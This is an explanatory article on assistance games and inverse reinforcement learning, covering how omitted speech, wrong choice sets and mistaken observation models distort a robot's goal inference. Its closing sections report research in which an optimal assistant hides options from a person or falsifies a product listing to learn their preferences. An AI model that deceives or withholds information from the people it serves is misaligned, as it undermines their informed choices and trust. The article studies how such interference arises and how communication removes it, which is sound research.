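# How the assumed human action space shapes what assistance algorithms recommend

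## What assistance algorithms assume about the person they help

An assistance algorithm chooses a machine's actions to help a particular person, usually when nobody has told the machine exactly what that person wants. It assumes a set of actions the person can take (the *human action space*), a description of what the person can see before acting, and a rule for predicting which action the person takes given a goal and a situation (the *human model*).

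When a household robot clears up a kitchen after dinner, the person it works for can walk over and put a plate on the rack, say "leave the big pan", hand over the rest of the washing-up and go to bed, or press the robot's stop button. The designer has to decide which of these actions to include in the robot's model of the person. A model with only walking and moving plates is smaller and easier to compute with, but a robot using it can't connect the remark about the pan with anything the person might want.

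A *state* is a description of the world at one moment, including where the plates are, where the person stands, and whether the robot is on. An *action* is one option open to a person or machine in a state. A *reward* is a number that scores what happens, and an *observation* is whatever a person or machine perceives of the state, which may be only a small part of it. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of methods for inferring preferences from behaviour, restricts the policy to the actions that are *feasible* in the current state. This restriction matters here because a person washing dishes at the sink cannot press a stop button across the room.

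### The assistance game

The usual formal statement comes from Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their model, now generally called an *assistance game*, has two players, a human and a robot, who share one payoff. Its ingredients are:

- a set of world states S;
- a human action set A_H and a robot action set A_R;
- a transition rule T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R), the probability of each next state given the present state and both players' actions;
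- a set Θ of possible reward parameters, and a reward function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) that depends on which θ in Θ is the true one;
- a starting distribution over states and parameters, and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less.

Play begins with a draw of the starting state and θ. The person sees θ; the robot knows only the distribution it came from. At every step both players see the state, choose an action, receive the same reward and see what the other did. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, write the human policy as π_H(a_H | s, θ) and the assistant's as π_R(a_R | h), where h is the history of states and of both players' actions. A pair of policies then has the score

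J(π_H, π_R) = E[ Σ γ^(t−1) R(s_t, a_H,t, a_R,t; θ) ],

with the sum running over time steps t and E standing for the average over everything random.

The human action set affects this score in four ways. Human actions help determine the next state, and the reward depends on them. The human policy is a distribution over them. They are also part of the history that the assistant's policy depends on, and the assistant learns about the reward parameters θ only from these actions, because it never sees θ directly.

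An example from the 2016 paper illustrates the last route. A person and a robot make office supplies. The person goes first and can make two items, so A_H contains three actions: two staples, one of each, or two paperclips. The robot then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ, somewhere between 0 and 1, and a staple is worth 1 − θ. If θ is 1/2, any two items the person makes are worth 1 point in total, so someone working alone would have no particular use for the option of making one of each. But the option is useful when a robot is watching, because if both players treat it as a sign of balanced tastes, the robot responds with 50 of each, worth 50 points.

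If that option is removed from A_H, the person has to make two of a kind. A robot with a uniform prior over θ sees the person make two paperclips, infers that θ is between 1/2 and 1, takes the average of 3/4, and makes 90 paperclips, which are worth 45 points to this person. Removing the option changed the robot's output, even though the person's remaining actions could produce just as much value as the removed one.

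*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a repeated game. In each round, the person sees θ and acts, then the assistant sees the action and responds. An assistant policy is a table with one row for each human action. In the office supplies example, the table has three rows with three possible entries each, so there are 27 policies. Removing the person's one-of-each option leaves two rows and nine policies. The assistant has no response to an action outside the assumed set, because the table has no row for it.

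In the 2016 game, both players see the whole state. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. It adds a set of possible human observations and a function that gives the probability of each observation after each pair of actions. The person's policy then depends on their past observations and actions instead of the state.

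Emmons and colleagues also describe how to add speech. They choose a *message set* M and replace A_H with A_H × M, so that the person picks a physical action and a message together on every turn. Four physical actions and ten messages make forty combined actions. The messages affect only what the assistant observes. For the kitchen robot to take account of the remark about the pan, its designer has to make this replacement or an equivalent one, as well as fit a microphone.

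### Hidden goals before 2016

Fern and Tadepalli (2010) in *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants*, and later Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, describe the *hidden-goal Markov decision process*. A Markov decision process is a model of states, actions and rewards in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. In the hidden-goal version, a person and an assistant take turns, and the assistant sees everything except the person's goal. Each has their own set of actions, and the two sets can differ. In a cooking task, the user can open shelves, fetch ingredients, pour, mix, heat, bake and put things back. The assistant can do all of that except pour and put things back. Fern and colleagues withheld pouring because it is irreversible.

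Their most realistic case was a desktop assistant for finding folders. The user wants to open or save a file in one of 226 folders. The assistant recommends three folders and takes the user straight to the first. The user can either choose a recommended folder or select a different one, after which the assistant can revise its three suggestions. Each click carries a one-point penalty. The model gives the user no way to type the folder's name or tell the assistant that the file belongs with yesterday's.

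An assistant could ask the user questions, but Fern and Tadepalli left such communication out because they said it was often difficult, given "the language mismatch between the human and the computer". The framework allows it, and both papers suggest treating simple communication as an action that changes some part of the state. That reason is much weaker now than it was in 2010, but researchers have continued to leave communication out. Laidlaw and colleagues, for example, define more than 20,000 possible actions in a version of the building game Minecraft, and all of them are moving, placing a block, breaking a block or pausing.

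In the hidden-goal model, the person's policy is a fixed part of the environment, and Fern and colleagues assume that the person is oblivious to the assistant. The 2016 game by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead makes the person a player who knows that the robot is watching. Choosing an action partly because of what the robot will learn from it makes sense only if the person knows this.

### Evidence, moves and influence

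*Inverse reinforcement learning* treats a human action as evidence of a goal. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Later versions relax "optimal" to *Boltzmann-rational*: the person chooses better actions more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of their value. On seeing action a in state s, the algorithm updates its probabilities over θ by

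P(θ | s, a) ∝ P(θ) · exp(β Q(s, a; θ)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′; θ)).

Here Q is the value of an action under θ, including later rewards, and β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. The sum in the denominator runs over every a′ in the human action space, so the evidence in an action comes from comparing it with the other actions in that space. If the space held only one action, the fraction would equal 1 under every θ, and observing the person would give the algorithm no information about θ. Rawat and Rust describe what they believe is the largest published application, a model of route preferences that engineers fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips. In that model, a trip over a hill is informative because the driver could have gone around it.

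In an assistance game, a person's action both affects the world and gives the robot evidence about the person's goal. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, someone who makes coffee efficiently in front of a robot gets their coffee but teaches the robot poorly. They might do better to explain the steps or show where the spare supplies are. Standard inverse reinforcement learning can't account for this teaching because it assumes the person acts as if alone. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) describe how the robot uses an assumed human policy to update its belief (its probabilities over goals) after each human action, while the person's best choice depends on that belief. What an action conveys therefore depends on what the person would have done under every other goal, so a designer cannot set the meaning of each action separately.

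*Empowerment* treats the action as the thing to make influential. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment* (2005), proposed it as a measure of how much control an animal or artificial agent has over what it goes on to perceive. They regard a sequence of actions as a signal that the agent sends, and the agent's later sensor reading as the signal that arrives. The *mutual information* between the two is the number of bits that the later reading carries, on average, about the actions:

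I(A; S′) = Σ p(a) p(s′ | a) log₂ [ p(s′ | a) / p(s′) ].

Empowerment is the *channel capacity*, which is the largest value this quantity can take over all ways of choosing the actions:

E = max I(A; S′), over all distributions p(a).

Four actions that each lead with certainty to a different result give 2 bits. If two of the four have the same result, they count as one action, and the figure falls to log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits. If the door has jammed and every action leaves the agent where it was, the figure is zero.

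To use empowerment for assistance, the designer scores the person's channel instead of the machine's own. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) defines human empowerment for a given robot policy, so a robot lowers the score by blocking doorways and raises it by opening them. Over T steps the score cannot exceed T · log₂ |A_H| bits, where |A_H| is the number of human actions, so the limit for three steps is 6 bits with four actions and 9 bits with eight. The definition includes no goals, whereas a *human power metric* starts from the goals a person might have and how well they could attain them, given a model of how they really behave. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe the maximising behaviour as a device for scoring the state and say that it does not model what the human will do.

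### Four ways to get the person wrong

The model can omit an action that is available to the person. If the kitchen robot's list leaves out speech and the person says "leave the big pan", software that has to label every moment with a listed action may well record the person as doing nothing. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, observe that the mismatch is easy to detect when the person does something the model rules out, and that the robot should then revert to a safe default. This works only if the software can register that something off the list has happened. It doesn't help when the person could have taken the unlisted action but chose a listed one. Everything the robot observes then fits its model, but the sum in the updating formula is missing the term for the unlisted action. An omission also distorts planning, because a robot whose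 model contains no stop button assigns no value to pausing so that someone can press it.

The opposite mistake is to include an action that was not really available to the person. Freedman and colleagues describe a shopper who is faced with two packets of peanuts, notices only the more expensive one in flashy packaging, and buys it. If the robot's *choice set* (the options it assumes the person was choosing among) includes the cheaper packet, it will infer that the shopper prefers flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts. A robot at home would similarly misread a person's preferences if it counted a mug on a shelf they cannot reach as an option.

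An assistance algorithm can also list the person's actions correctly but be wrong about what the person has observed. For example, a robot moves the car keys from the table to a hook while the person is upstairs, and the person comes down and starts opening drawers. If the model assumes the person saw the keys being moved, it will infer that they are looking for something else, and the robot may start fetching batteries. This error can be hard to separate from a wrongly listed action. In the peanut example, one could say either that the cheap packet wasn't among the shopper's options or that it was and the shopper failed to see it. The choice affects how to correct the model, because removing the cheap packet from the list excludes it permanently, whereas correcting the observation function makes it an option again once somebody points it out.

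Finally, the model can include an action but mispredict how people will use it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac use two human models that choose from the same list of actions. One describes a person who acts as though the robot were not there, and the other describes a person who chooses actions partly for what they will convey. A robot that assumes the wrong model will misread ordinary behaviour. This category also includes mistakes about how reliably people choose, how they think the world works, and when they press a stop button. A model might predict that a person will press the button exactly when the robot is about to do harm. The simplest form of the off-switch game, a small model of a human who can shut a robot down, makes roughly this assumption. Real people might also press the button because the robot is noisy, or fail to press it because they are on the phone.

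If an algorithm that infers goals assigns an action zero probability under every goal, it effectively omits that action from the person's action space. The formula for channel-capacity empowerment contains no prediction of what the person will do, so a wrong prediction cannot change the score. A working stop button therefore counts fully even if the person would never think of pressing it.

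## Inferring goals when the list of possible actions is wrong

Inverse reinforcement learning compares what a person did with everything else on an assumed list of actions. People also give a robot evidence about their goals when they speak to it, push its arm, press its stop button or leave it alone. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that one formula can handle all these signals, provided the designer can specify what else the person could have done in each case.

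### Every signal as a choice

The framework has two parts. The choice set C contains everything the person could have done at that moment. The *grounding function* ψ maps each option in C to a *trajectory* (a sequence of robot states and actions) or to a probability distribution over trajectories. The framework needs this mapping because the reward function scores only what the robot does, and the person's choice may be a sentence or a button press.

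A person whose reward function is r picks option c with probability

P(c | r, C) = exp(β r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β r(ψ(c′))),

where the sum runs over every c′ in C. This is the Boltzmann-rational rule again, with the reward of a trajectory in place of the value of an action. If an option maps to several possible trajectories, their average reward takes the place of r(ψ(c)). On observing c, the robot updates its belief as before: it multiplies the prior probability of each r by P(c | r, C) and rescales the results to sum to 1.

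With a very large β, the robot keeps only the reward functions under which c scores at least as well as everything else in C.

| Signal | What the person could have done | What each option means for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Shown any possible trajectory | That trajectory |
| Comparison | Picked either of two displayed trajectories | The one picked |
| Physical correction | Pushed the robot in any direction, by any amount | The planned path, bent smoothly to fit the push |
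| Instruction | Said anything in the system's set of utterances | Any trajectory that fits the words, all equally likely |
| Switching off | Pressed "off" or done nothing | "Off": stay put from now on. Nothing: finish the plan |

Comparisons are the only signal that shows the person the options. For the other signals, the designer has to guess which options the person was choosing from, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can make the inference worse.

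Under the entry for "off", pressing the button means the person would rather have the robot stay where it is than finish its plan. Researchers still use this two-option set, for example in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026).

The meaning of an instruction depends heavily on what the person could have said but didn't. A robot that stands still has obeyed "Do not go into the water", but a person who wanted it to stand still would probably have said so. The formula accounts for this by including "stay where you are" in the denominator. If the designer leaves that sentence out of the set of utterances, the robot loses its reason to rule out standing still.

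A person who can both push the robot and switch it off also chooses which kind of feedback to give. Jeon and colleagues call this the *meta-choice* and apply the same rule to it, with a separate reliability parameter, β₀. They simulated a person supervising a robot in a grid with lava. In one layout, every correction led through the lava, so the sensible response was to press "off". A robot that took the unused corrections into account became more confident that lava was bad than one that considered only the button. In another layout, the person corrected the robot instead of switching it off, which was evidence that reaching the goal mattered.

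This extra inference depends on the person knowing about both channels and choosing between them deliberately. In a real home, somebody may press "off" because nobody told them that the arm responds to a push. When the simulated person picked a channel at random, a robot that assumed a deliberate choice formed badly distorted beliefs and performed worse. When the person was at least moderately deliberate, getting β₀ wrong distorted the robot's beliefs very little.

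### What silence is worth

A robot is tidying a living room while the person on the sofa says nothing. Before observing this silence, the robot assigned equal probability to the person liking and disliking the tidying. If they like it, silence is worth +1, because the tidying goes on, and saying "stop" is worth −1. If they dislike it, the two values swap. Let β be 1.

If the robot's list contains both silence and "stop", someone who likes the tidying stays silent with probability e / (e + e⁻¹), or 0.88, and someone who dislikes it stays silent with probability 0.12. Silence therefore raises the robot's belief that the person approves from 50% to 88%. If the list contains only silence, both probabilities are 1 and the belief stays at 50%.

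If the person could not have spoken or been heard, for example because they were asleep or the robot's microphone was broken, the robot would have heard nothing whatever they thought of the tidying, so it should stay at 50%. If they could easily have spoken, their silence is evidence, and the robot should move to 88%.

The mistake grows if the robot treats every minute of silence as a new choice. Each minute then multiplies its estimated odds that the person approves by e², or about 7.4. After three minutes, the robot assigns a 99.75% probability to a sleeping person approving of what it is doing.

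One remedy is to make the robot uncertain about which actions are on the list. If it starts with a 50% belief that the person can speak, its belief that the person approves is only 63% after one minute of silence and 56% after ten. This belief falls because even a contented person in this model says "stop" by mistake 12% of the time, so a long silence increasingly suggests that the person cannot speak.

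### Wrong lists in a gridworld

Freedman and colleagues simulated the same kind of mistake with longer lists of demonstrations. They left out cases in which the person did something that wasn't on the robot's list. They sorted the rest by how the robot's list overlapped with the person's real one and by whether the person could choose the best option on either list.

Each of their four worlds is a grid of 20 by 20 squares with varying amounts of lava. The robot starts in the upper-left corner, can move in eight directions, and has 35 steps to reach a goal in the lower-right corner. It knows how much the goal is worth but must infer how the person values lava and each extra step. Freedman and colleagues collected every demonstration that would be optimal under some setting of these values, then randomly drew pairs of lists from them. They drew six pairs per class in each world, so each class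 has 24 cases.

The simulated person gave the best demonstration on their own list. The robot then updated its beliefs twice, once using the person's real list and once using the wrong one, and planned a route from each set of beliefs. *Regret* is the true reward the robot loses by using the wrong list, so it is negative when the mistake helps. *Entropy* measures how spread out the robot's beliefs are. If the wrong list leaves them too concentrated, the robot is overconfident.

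| Class | Robot's list, compared with the person's | Best option | Robot's confidence | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Smaller | On both lists | Too high (average entropy gap 0.256) | 0.04 |
| A2 | Larger | On both lists | Too low (average entropy gap −0.256) | −0.04 |
| A3 | Partly overlapping | On both lists | Tends to be too high | −0.001 |
| B2 | Larger | Only on the robot's | Tends to be too low | 0.228 |
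| B3 | Partly overlapping | Only on the robot's | No clear direction | 2.059 |

There is no class B1, because a robot list that is smaller than the person's cannot contain an option the person lacks.

Median regret was zero in all five classes, so the wrong list often made no difference to the robot's route. The high mean in B3 comes from a few cases with very high regret. The worst had a regret of 24.7, half of the class's total, whereas the worst case was 1.64 in B2 and 1.17 in A3.

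These disasters can happen when the person's demonstration is the worst one on the robot's list. In one example, the person has only two routes, both long and full of lava, and picks the one with slightly less lava. The robot's list contains that route and several shorter ones with less lava, so the robot infers that the person likes lava and likes taking a long time, when the opposite is true. In B2, the robot's list also includes the route the person rejected, which gives the robot at least one worse option for comparison. In the matching B2 example, the robot still correctly infers that lava is bad.

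The figures for A1 and A2 are equal in size and opposite in sign, and Freedman and colleagues prove a theorem that explains why. The theorem assumes that the two lists are drawn at random, with any pair as likely as the same pair swapped, and that the person would give the same demonstration from either list. Let R(X, c) be the reward the robot earns after interpreting demonstration c with list X. If the person's list is X and the robot's is Y, regret is R(X, c) − R(Y, c). Swapping the lists reverses the sign of the regret, and both arrangements are equally likely, so expected regret is zero.

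The condition about swapping is strong. When designers routinely leave out speech, their errors all go in the same direction and don't cancel out. The condition about the demonstration can fail when the best option is missing from the person's list. Even when both conditions hold, an average of zero is a poor guide to how any one robot will do, since regret in A1 and A2 had a standard deviation of 0.49.

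Freedman and colleagues also tested a mistake that a real person might cause. In a fifth gridworld, the simulated person considered only routes that end at the goal, because the word "goal" can suggest an ending. The robot treated the goal as one feature among several, and its list of possible routes included one that avoided the lava but never reached the goal. The person had not considered this route and demonstrated a long one through lava. The robot took this as a rejection of the lava-free route, and its regret was 0.666.

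The paper's tentative advice is to give the robot a large list, since this makes the mildly helpful class A2 more likely and the disastrous class B3 less likely. The benefit in A2 is tiny compared with its spread, so the main reason to use a large list is to avoid B3. The drawback is that any option added without checking that the person has it might turn out to be the best one, which would move the situation from the A classes, where mean regret is close to zero, to B2, where it is 0.228. A list that was too large also caused the goal-bias mistake and the 88% belief about a sleeping person.

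Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that random lists of actions are unrealistic and that their worlds are simple. They suggest that a robot could also check its list with the person when a choice looks implausible.

### Why a missing option can push belief either way

In the gridworlds, robots with lists that were too small tended to be overconfident. In the living room, the robot with the smaller list was the less confident one. Both results follow from the same formula. If an algorithm drops option d from list C, the probability of the observed choice c under each goal θ becomes

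P(c | θ, C without d) = P(c | θ, C) / (1 − P(d | θ, C)).

Dropping d therefore gives the biggest boost to the goals under which the person would probably have chosen d. This makes the robot more confident if the evidence already favours those goals and less confident if it counts against them.

Adding one more remark to the living-room example shows both effects. The person can now also say "thanks", which leaves the robot tidying just as silence does and so has the same value. The person stays silent, and the robot's belief that they approve depends on its list:

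| Options on the robot's list | Belief that the person approves |
|---|---|
| Silence, "stop", "thanks" | 81% |
| Silence, "stop" | 88% |
| Silence, "thanks" | 50% |
| Silence and three wordings of "stop" | 94% |

Leaving "thanks" out of the list of possible actions raises the robot's belief from 81% to 88%, while leaving out "stop" lowers it to 50%. A designer who knows only that the list is too short therefore can't tell whether the robot's belief is too high or too low.

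### Counting the same option twice

Listing three wordings of "stop" separately raises the belief from 88% to 94%, even though they give the person no more control over the robot than one wording does. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) examines this problem for routes through space. If two equally good routes lead left and right around an obstacle, the Boltzmann rule gives each a probability of 0.5. Adding two more routes on the right, almost identical to the one already there, lowers the probability of going left to 0.25.

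Their alternative, LESS, divides each route's exponentiated reward by a measure of how many routes are similar to it. Exact duplicates then share the probability that a single option would have had. In the living room example, if options with the same effect on the robot count as duplicates, LESS gives 88% for every list in the table that includes "stop".

Bobu and colleagues tested how people choose by showing online participants a small grid with an obstacle in the middle. Among those offered one good route on each side, 47.5% went left. Among 37 others, who had three good routes on the right instead of one, 41% went left. For this second group, the Boltzmann rule predicted 23% and LESS predicted 47.5%. The result fits the Boltzmann prediction poorly, but the sample is too small to show that LESS is exactly right.

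A robot that learns from demonstrations using the Boltzmann rule infers too little from a route that resembles many others and too much from one that resembles few. This causes problems in practice because nobody can list every path a robot arm might take, so software compares the demonstration with a random sample of paths. Bobu and colleagues had 12 people guide an arm carrying a coffee mug, then repeated the inference with different samples. In a task about keeping the mug away from a laptop, LESS gave more consistent answers than the Boltzmann rule with samples of 10, 30 or 100 paths, but the difference disappeared at 300. When they pooled all 12 people's demonstrations, the Boltzmann rule was more consistent. They could not check which answers were correct because they had no independent record of what each person wanted.

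### What the person knew and noticed

In 2017 Steinhardt and Evans described how wrong assumptions about a person's available actions and information distort inferred values. If an algorithm's model includes an action the person cannot take, the algorithm may infer that they strongly prefer not to take it. To illustrate wrong assumptions about information, they describe a person who walks to a cafe that has already closed. An algorithm that assumes the person knew it was closed will infer that they wanted a walk. An assistant relying on that inference might suggest a walking route when it should tell the person the cafe's opening hours.

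A model can be wrong about a person's goals and still predict their behaviour well. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve something important on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts their behaviour correctly 99% of the time.

The algorithm may also lack information that the person had. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of doctors who prescribe treatment A to the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to everyone else. If the records omit blood pressure, standard inverse reinforcement learning may infer that B is better and that doctors choose the wrong treatment 25% of the time.

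Their method first finds the reward function that best explains the recorded data. It then holds that function fixed and looks for the smallest separate adjustments for each patient's history that would make the doctors' decisions look close to optimal. Large adjustments suggest that something important is missing from the records. The method cannot identify what is missing, and because it assumes the doctors are competent, it would also attribute their real mistakes to missing information.

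People can also overlook options that are available to them. *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (2021) analyses the deductibles that households chose for car collision insurance, meaning the amount they would pay before the insurer paid anything. For more than three in four households, the study's model could explain the choice only if the household had considered a limited set of the available options. Because these were real purchases, they are better evidence that people often consider only some of their options than random lists in a gridworld are.

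Attention can also be partial. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, studies comparisons in which a person picks the better of two answers, a common way of collecting preferences for training language models. The standard model sets the log-odds of a choice equal to the difference in reward, Δ. Xing replaces this with

log-odds = η + βΔ,

where β now varies with how easily people notice the difference between those two answers, and η covers habits such as favouring whichever answer comes first. An even split may mean that two answers are equally good, or that one contains a serious error that few people spotted.

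Uneven attention can reverse a ranking. In Xing's example, A is better than B, B is better than C, and most people choose the better option in each pair. But people are ten times as sensitive to the difference between B and C as to that between A and C. B therefore beats C by a wide margin while A beats C narrowly, and the standard method ranks B above A. Xing proves that researchers generally cannot separate reward, attention and habit using choices alone, however many they collect. Votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare language models, contain more circular preferences than chance would produce. Uneven attention would explain this, but so would differences in voters' tastes.

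### Learning the limits along with the goal

Some researchers try to infer a person's limits from their behaviour. In *inverse constraint learning*, an algorithm looks for rewarding behaviour that a skilled demonstrator avoided and infers that a constraint forbids it. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) infers both the constraints that several demonstrators share and the preferences that differ between them. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) uses expert demonstrations and, where necessary, generates artificial examples of what the experts did not do, using a learned model of how the world responds.

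These methods may recover something broader than the rule itself. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) argues that an algorithm trained on a driver's demonstrations of avoiding a tree learns a region that includes both the tree and every state from which hitting it is unavoidable. That region depends on how well the vehicle brakes and steers, so a constraint learned from a heavy truck would be too cautious for a nimbler vehicle avoiding the same tree.

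Li, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human*, do not use the person's actions as evidence. They consider people who teach a robot arm with a joystick that moves it along only one axis at a time. The joystick makes their demonstrations slow and jerky, and a robot that assumes they could have moved the arm freely may learn that slow, jerky movement is desirable.

The method scores each state by how close it seems to be to the goal, whatever action led there. It then extends these scores to states that the robot reaches on its own, provided they lie between states the method can already score with confidence. In one test, the demonstrator could move in four directions and the robot in eight, and only this method found the diagonal shortcut. On a real arm, a robot that copied the demonstrations took 100 seconds to pick up and place an object, while a robot trained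 with this method took 12.

The method needs a task with a recognisable end state, and it ignores what the person's choice of action could show about their goal. This is reasonable when a joystick determines most of the movement, but it would work poorly for the person on the sofa, whose "stop" is evidence of what they want but does not make the room tidier. Assistants that learn from speech as well as movement still need a list of what the person could have said.

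## What proofs say about speech and about what the person can see

In an assistance game, saying "leave the big pan" has no direct effect on the pan, so the sentence has value only if the robot then acts differently. It therefore matters whether the robot can still change its plans when the person speaks.

Many methods for learning what people want let them communicate only before the robot starts work. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this as an assistance game with two phases. In the *learning phase*, the person shows the robot what to do. In the *deployment phase*, the robot works alone and learns nothing more about the reward parameters θ, so its best policy is to act as if the true θ were the average under its current beliefs. If the person demonstrates the task as though the robot weren't there, the robot's best response is to run inverse reinforcement learning and then plan. Learning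 from comparisons fits the same framework. Emmons and colleagues describe it as a game in which the person sees two examples of the robot's behaviour and has only two actions, preferring the first or preferring the second.

Separating learning from acting delays the robot's help. In an example from *Helpfulness as a Key Metric of Human-Robot Collaboration* (2020), a person takes blueberries out of the refrigerator, and a robot that remembers previous mornings infers that the person is making a blueberry pie. The robot can preheat the oven or fetch the pie plate while the person carries on. Making the pie takes nine steps for the person alone and six with the robot's help. A robot that had to finish learning before it acted would watch all nine steps and could help only with the next pie.

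The person also has to guess in advance what the robot will need to know. In *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (2020), Woodward, Finn and Hausman point out that designers often collect rewards and demonstrations before training begins, when people are least certain what information would help. Someone demonstrating how to bake a pie may not think to mention that the plastic dish can't go in the oven. If the robot could ask questions while it worked, it could ask about the dish when it reached for it.

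*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah et al., 2020) argues for combining learning and acting in a single policy. According to the summary of this argument in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani et al., 2024), such a policy can produce teaching and active learning without a designer specifying either.

### Teaching with a physical act

A person can also teach without words. In the office supplies game, suppose θ is 0.49, so the person values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51.

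| The person makes | Value | The robot then makes | Value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

An expert who ignored the robot would make two staples. Someone who understands how the robot learns makes a different choice, which loses 0.02 points from their own output but gains 4.1 points from the robot's.

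Making one of each earns 51 points in total whatever θ is, and making two staples earns 92(1 − θ). One of each is therefore better than two staples when θ is above 41/92 (about 0.446) and, by symmetry, better than two paperclips when θ is below 51/92 (about 0.554). An expert who ignored the robot would choose one of each only when θ was exactly 0.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this game to prove that expert demonstration is not always the person's best response to a robot that expects it.

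If every θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely, teaching raises the average total only slightly, from 69 to 69.27. Telling the robot the exact value of θ would raise it only to 69.28, because the person's three actions already provide one signal for each of the robot's three options. If the person couldn't make one of each, telling the robot θ would add 0.28 points. How much a designer loses by omitting speech therefore depends on what the person's other actions can convey.

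Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching on a simulated grid. A simulated person steered the robot for the first half of the game, and the robot then continued alone from a random square. The expert went straight to the most rewarding area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. The teacher chose a path that maximised

reward of the path − η × (distance between the path's features and the target features)².

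The features record how close the path comes to particular places. The target is the average set of features the robot would expect from someone with the person's true reward function, and η sets how much reward the person will give up to match it. In one example, a person following this rule visited both rewarding areas. Over 500 randomly chosen reward functions, the robot performed significantly better after demonstrations that followed this rule than after expert demonstrations.

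Teaching worked best when the robot assumed that the person was fairly reliable but not perfect. A robot that assumed random behaviour learned nothing. One that assumed perfect behaviour expected the same path under many different reward functions, so the person could not show it which was right. The teachers were all simulated, and experiments on people are needed to determine how literally a robot should read a real person's demonstration.

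### When the assistant hides information

An assistant can also affect what the person sees before they choose. In an example from Emmons and colleagues, an assistant installs software on a remote machine that has logging turned off, and the installation works half the time. The person then decides whether to run an experiment. Running it is worth 1 point if the software works and −2 if it doesn't, while doing nothing is worth 0.

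If the assistant turns logging on, the person can see whether the installation worked and run the experiment only if it did, which averages 0.5 points. With logging off, running the experiment would average −0.5, so the person does nothing. The best assistant therefore turns logging on. But if a designer wrongly assumes that the person can see the result anyway, both options score 0.5 in the designer's model. The assistant has no reason to turn logging on, and even a tiny penalty for logging would be a reason to leave it off.

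Emmons and colleagues say that an action *interferes with observations* if another action would have the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but give the person more information. They prove that an assistant with no private information never needs to interfere if it and the person follow the best available pair of policies.

An assistant that knows something the person doesn't may have to interfere with what the person sees. Suppose a person is choosing among ten versions of CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on graphics chips. The person can see which versions are available, and the assistant can see which are compatible with the other software on the machine. Installing a version that is both available and compatible earns 1 point, and anything else earns nothing. If three versions are available and only one of them is compatible, a person who sees all three has a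 one-in-three chance of picking the right one. If the assistant hides the incompatible versions, the person always succeeds. In this game, every optimal pair of policies for the person and the assistant has the assistant hide something.

If the assistant can send messages, it can leave the list alone and tell the person which version to install. A person who knows the assistant's rule for hiding versions also learns more from the shortened list than from the full one, because the shortened list shows which versions are compatible. Emmons and colleagues prove that if they judge interference by the assistant's whole policy in this way, there is always an optimal pair of policies with no interference.

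### When the person cannot answer

In another example, a person is choosing between two computers for a job, both built around ordinary processors, one made by Intel and the other by AMD. The person slightly prefers one brand, and getting it is worth 1 point. The person also strongly prefers either computers built around ordinary processors or those built around graphics chips. The assistant will later have to choose between these two types for another job, which earns 10 points if it chooses correctly and nothing otherwise. The assistant knows neither preference.

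Someone who cares only about the immediate reward will pick the preferred brand, which tells the assistant nothing about the more important preference. The assistant can find out by altering the listing so that one of the computers appears to have graphics chips. The drawback is that the person then has only a 50% chance of getting the preferred brand for the first job. If all combinations of preferences are equally likely, the average payoffs are:

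| What the person does | What the assistant shows | First job | Second job | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the computer they prefer | The true listing | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Picks the computer they prefer | A false listing | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| Uses the choice as a code | The true listing | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| Picks the computer they prefer and states the other preference | The true listing | 1 | 10 | 11 |

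In the third row, the two players have agreed in advance that choosing the first computer means "I like graphics chips" and choosing the second means the opposite. Emmons and colleagues consider this implausible because the person would have to ignore which computer they prefer.

One proof shows that if the person simply picks the computer they prefer, every optimal policy for the assistant involves interference. This remains true when the assistant can send any message. It could ask which type of computer the person wants, but the person could answer only by choosing one. If the person can send messages too, there is an optimal pair of policies in which the person picks the computer they prefer and the assistant shows the true listing.

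This is the clearest proof that leaving speech out of the human action space changes what an assistant should do. The second and fourth rows differ only in whether the person can state a preference. Adding that ability changes the assistant's best policy from falsifying the listing to leaving it alone. If the designer left speech out of the model but the real person could speak, the assistant would mislead someone who would have answered a simple question.

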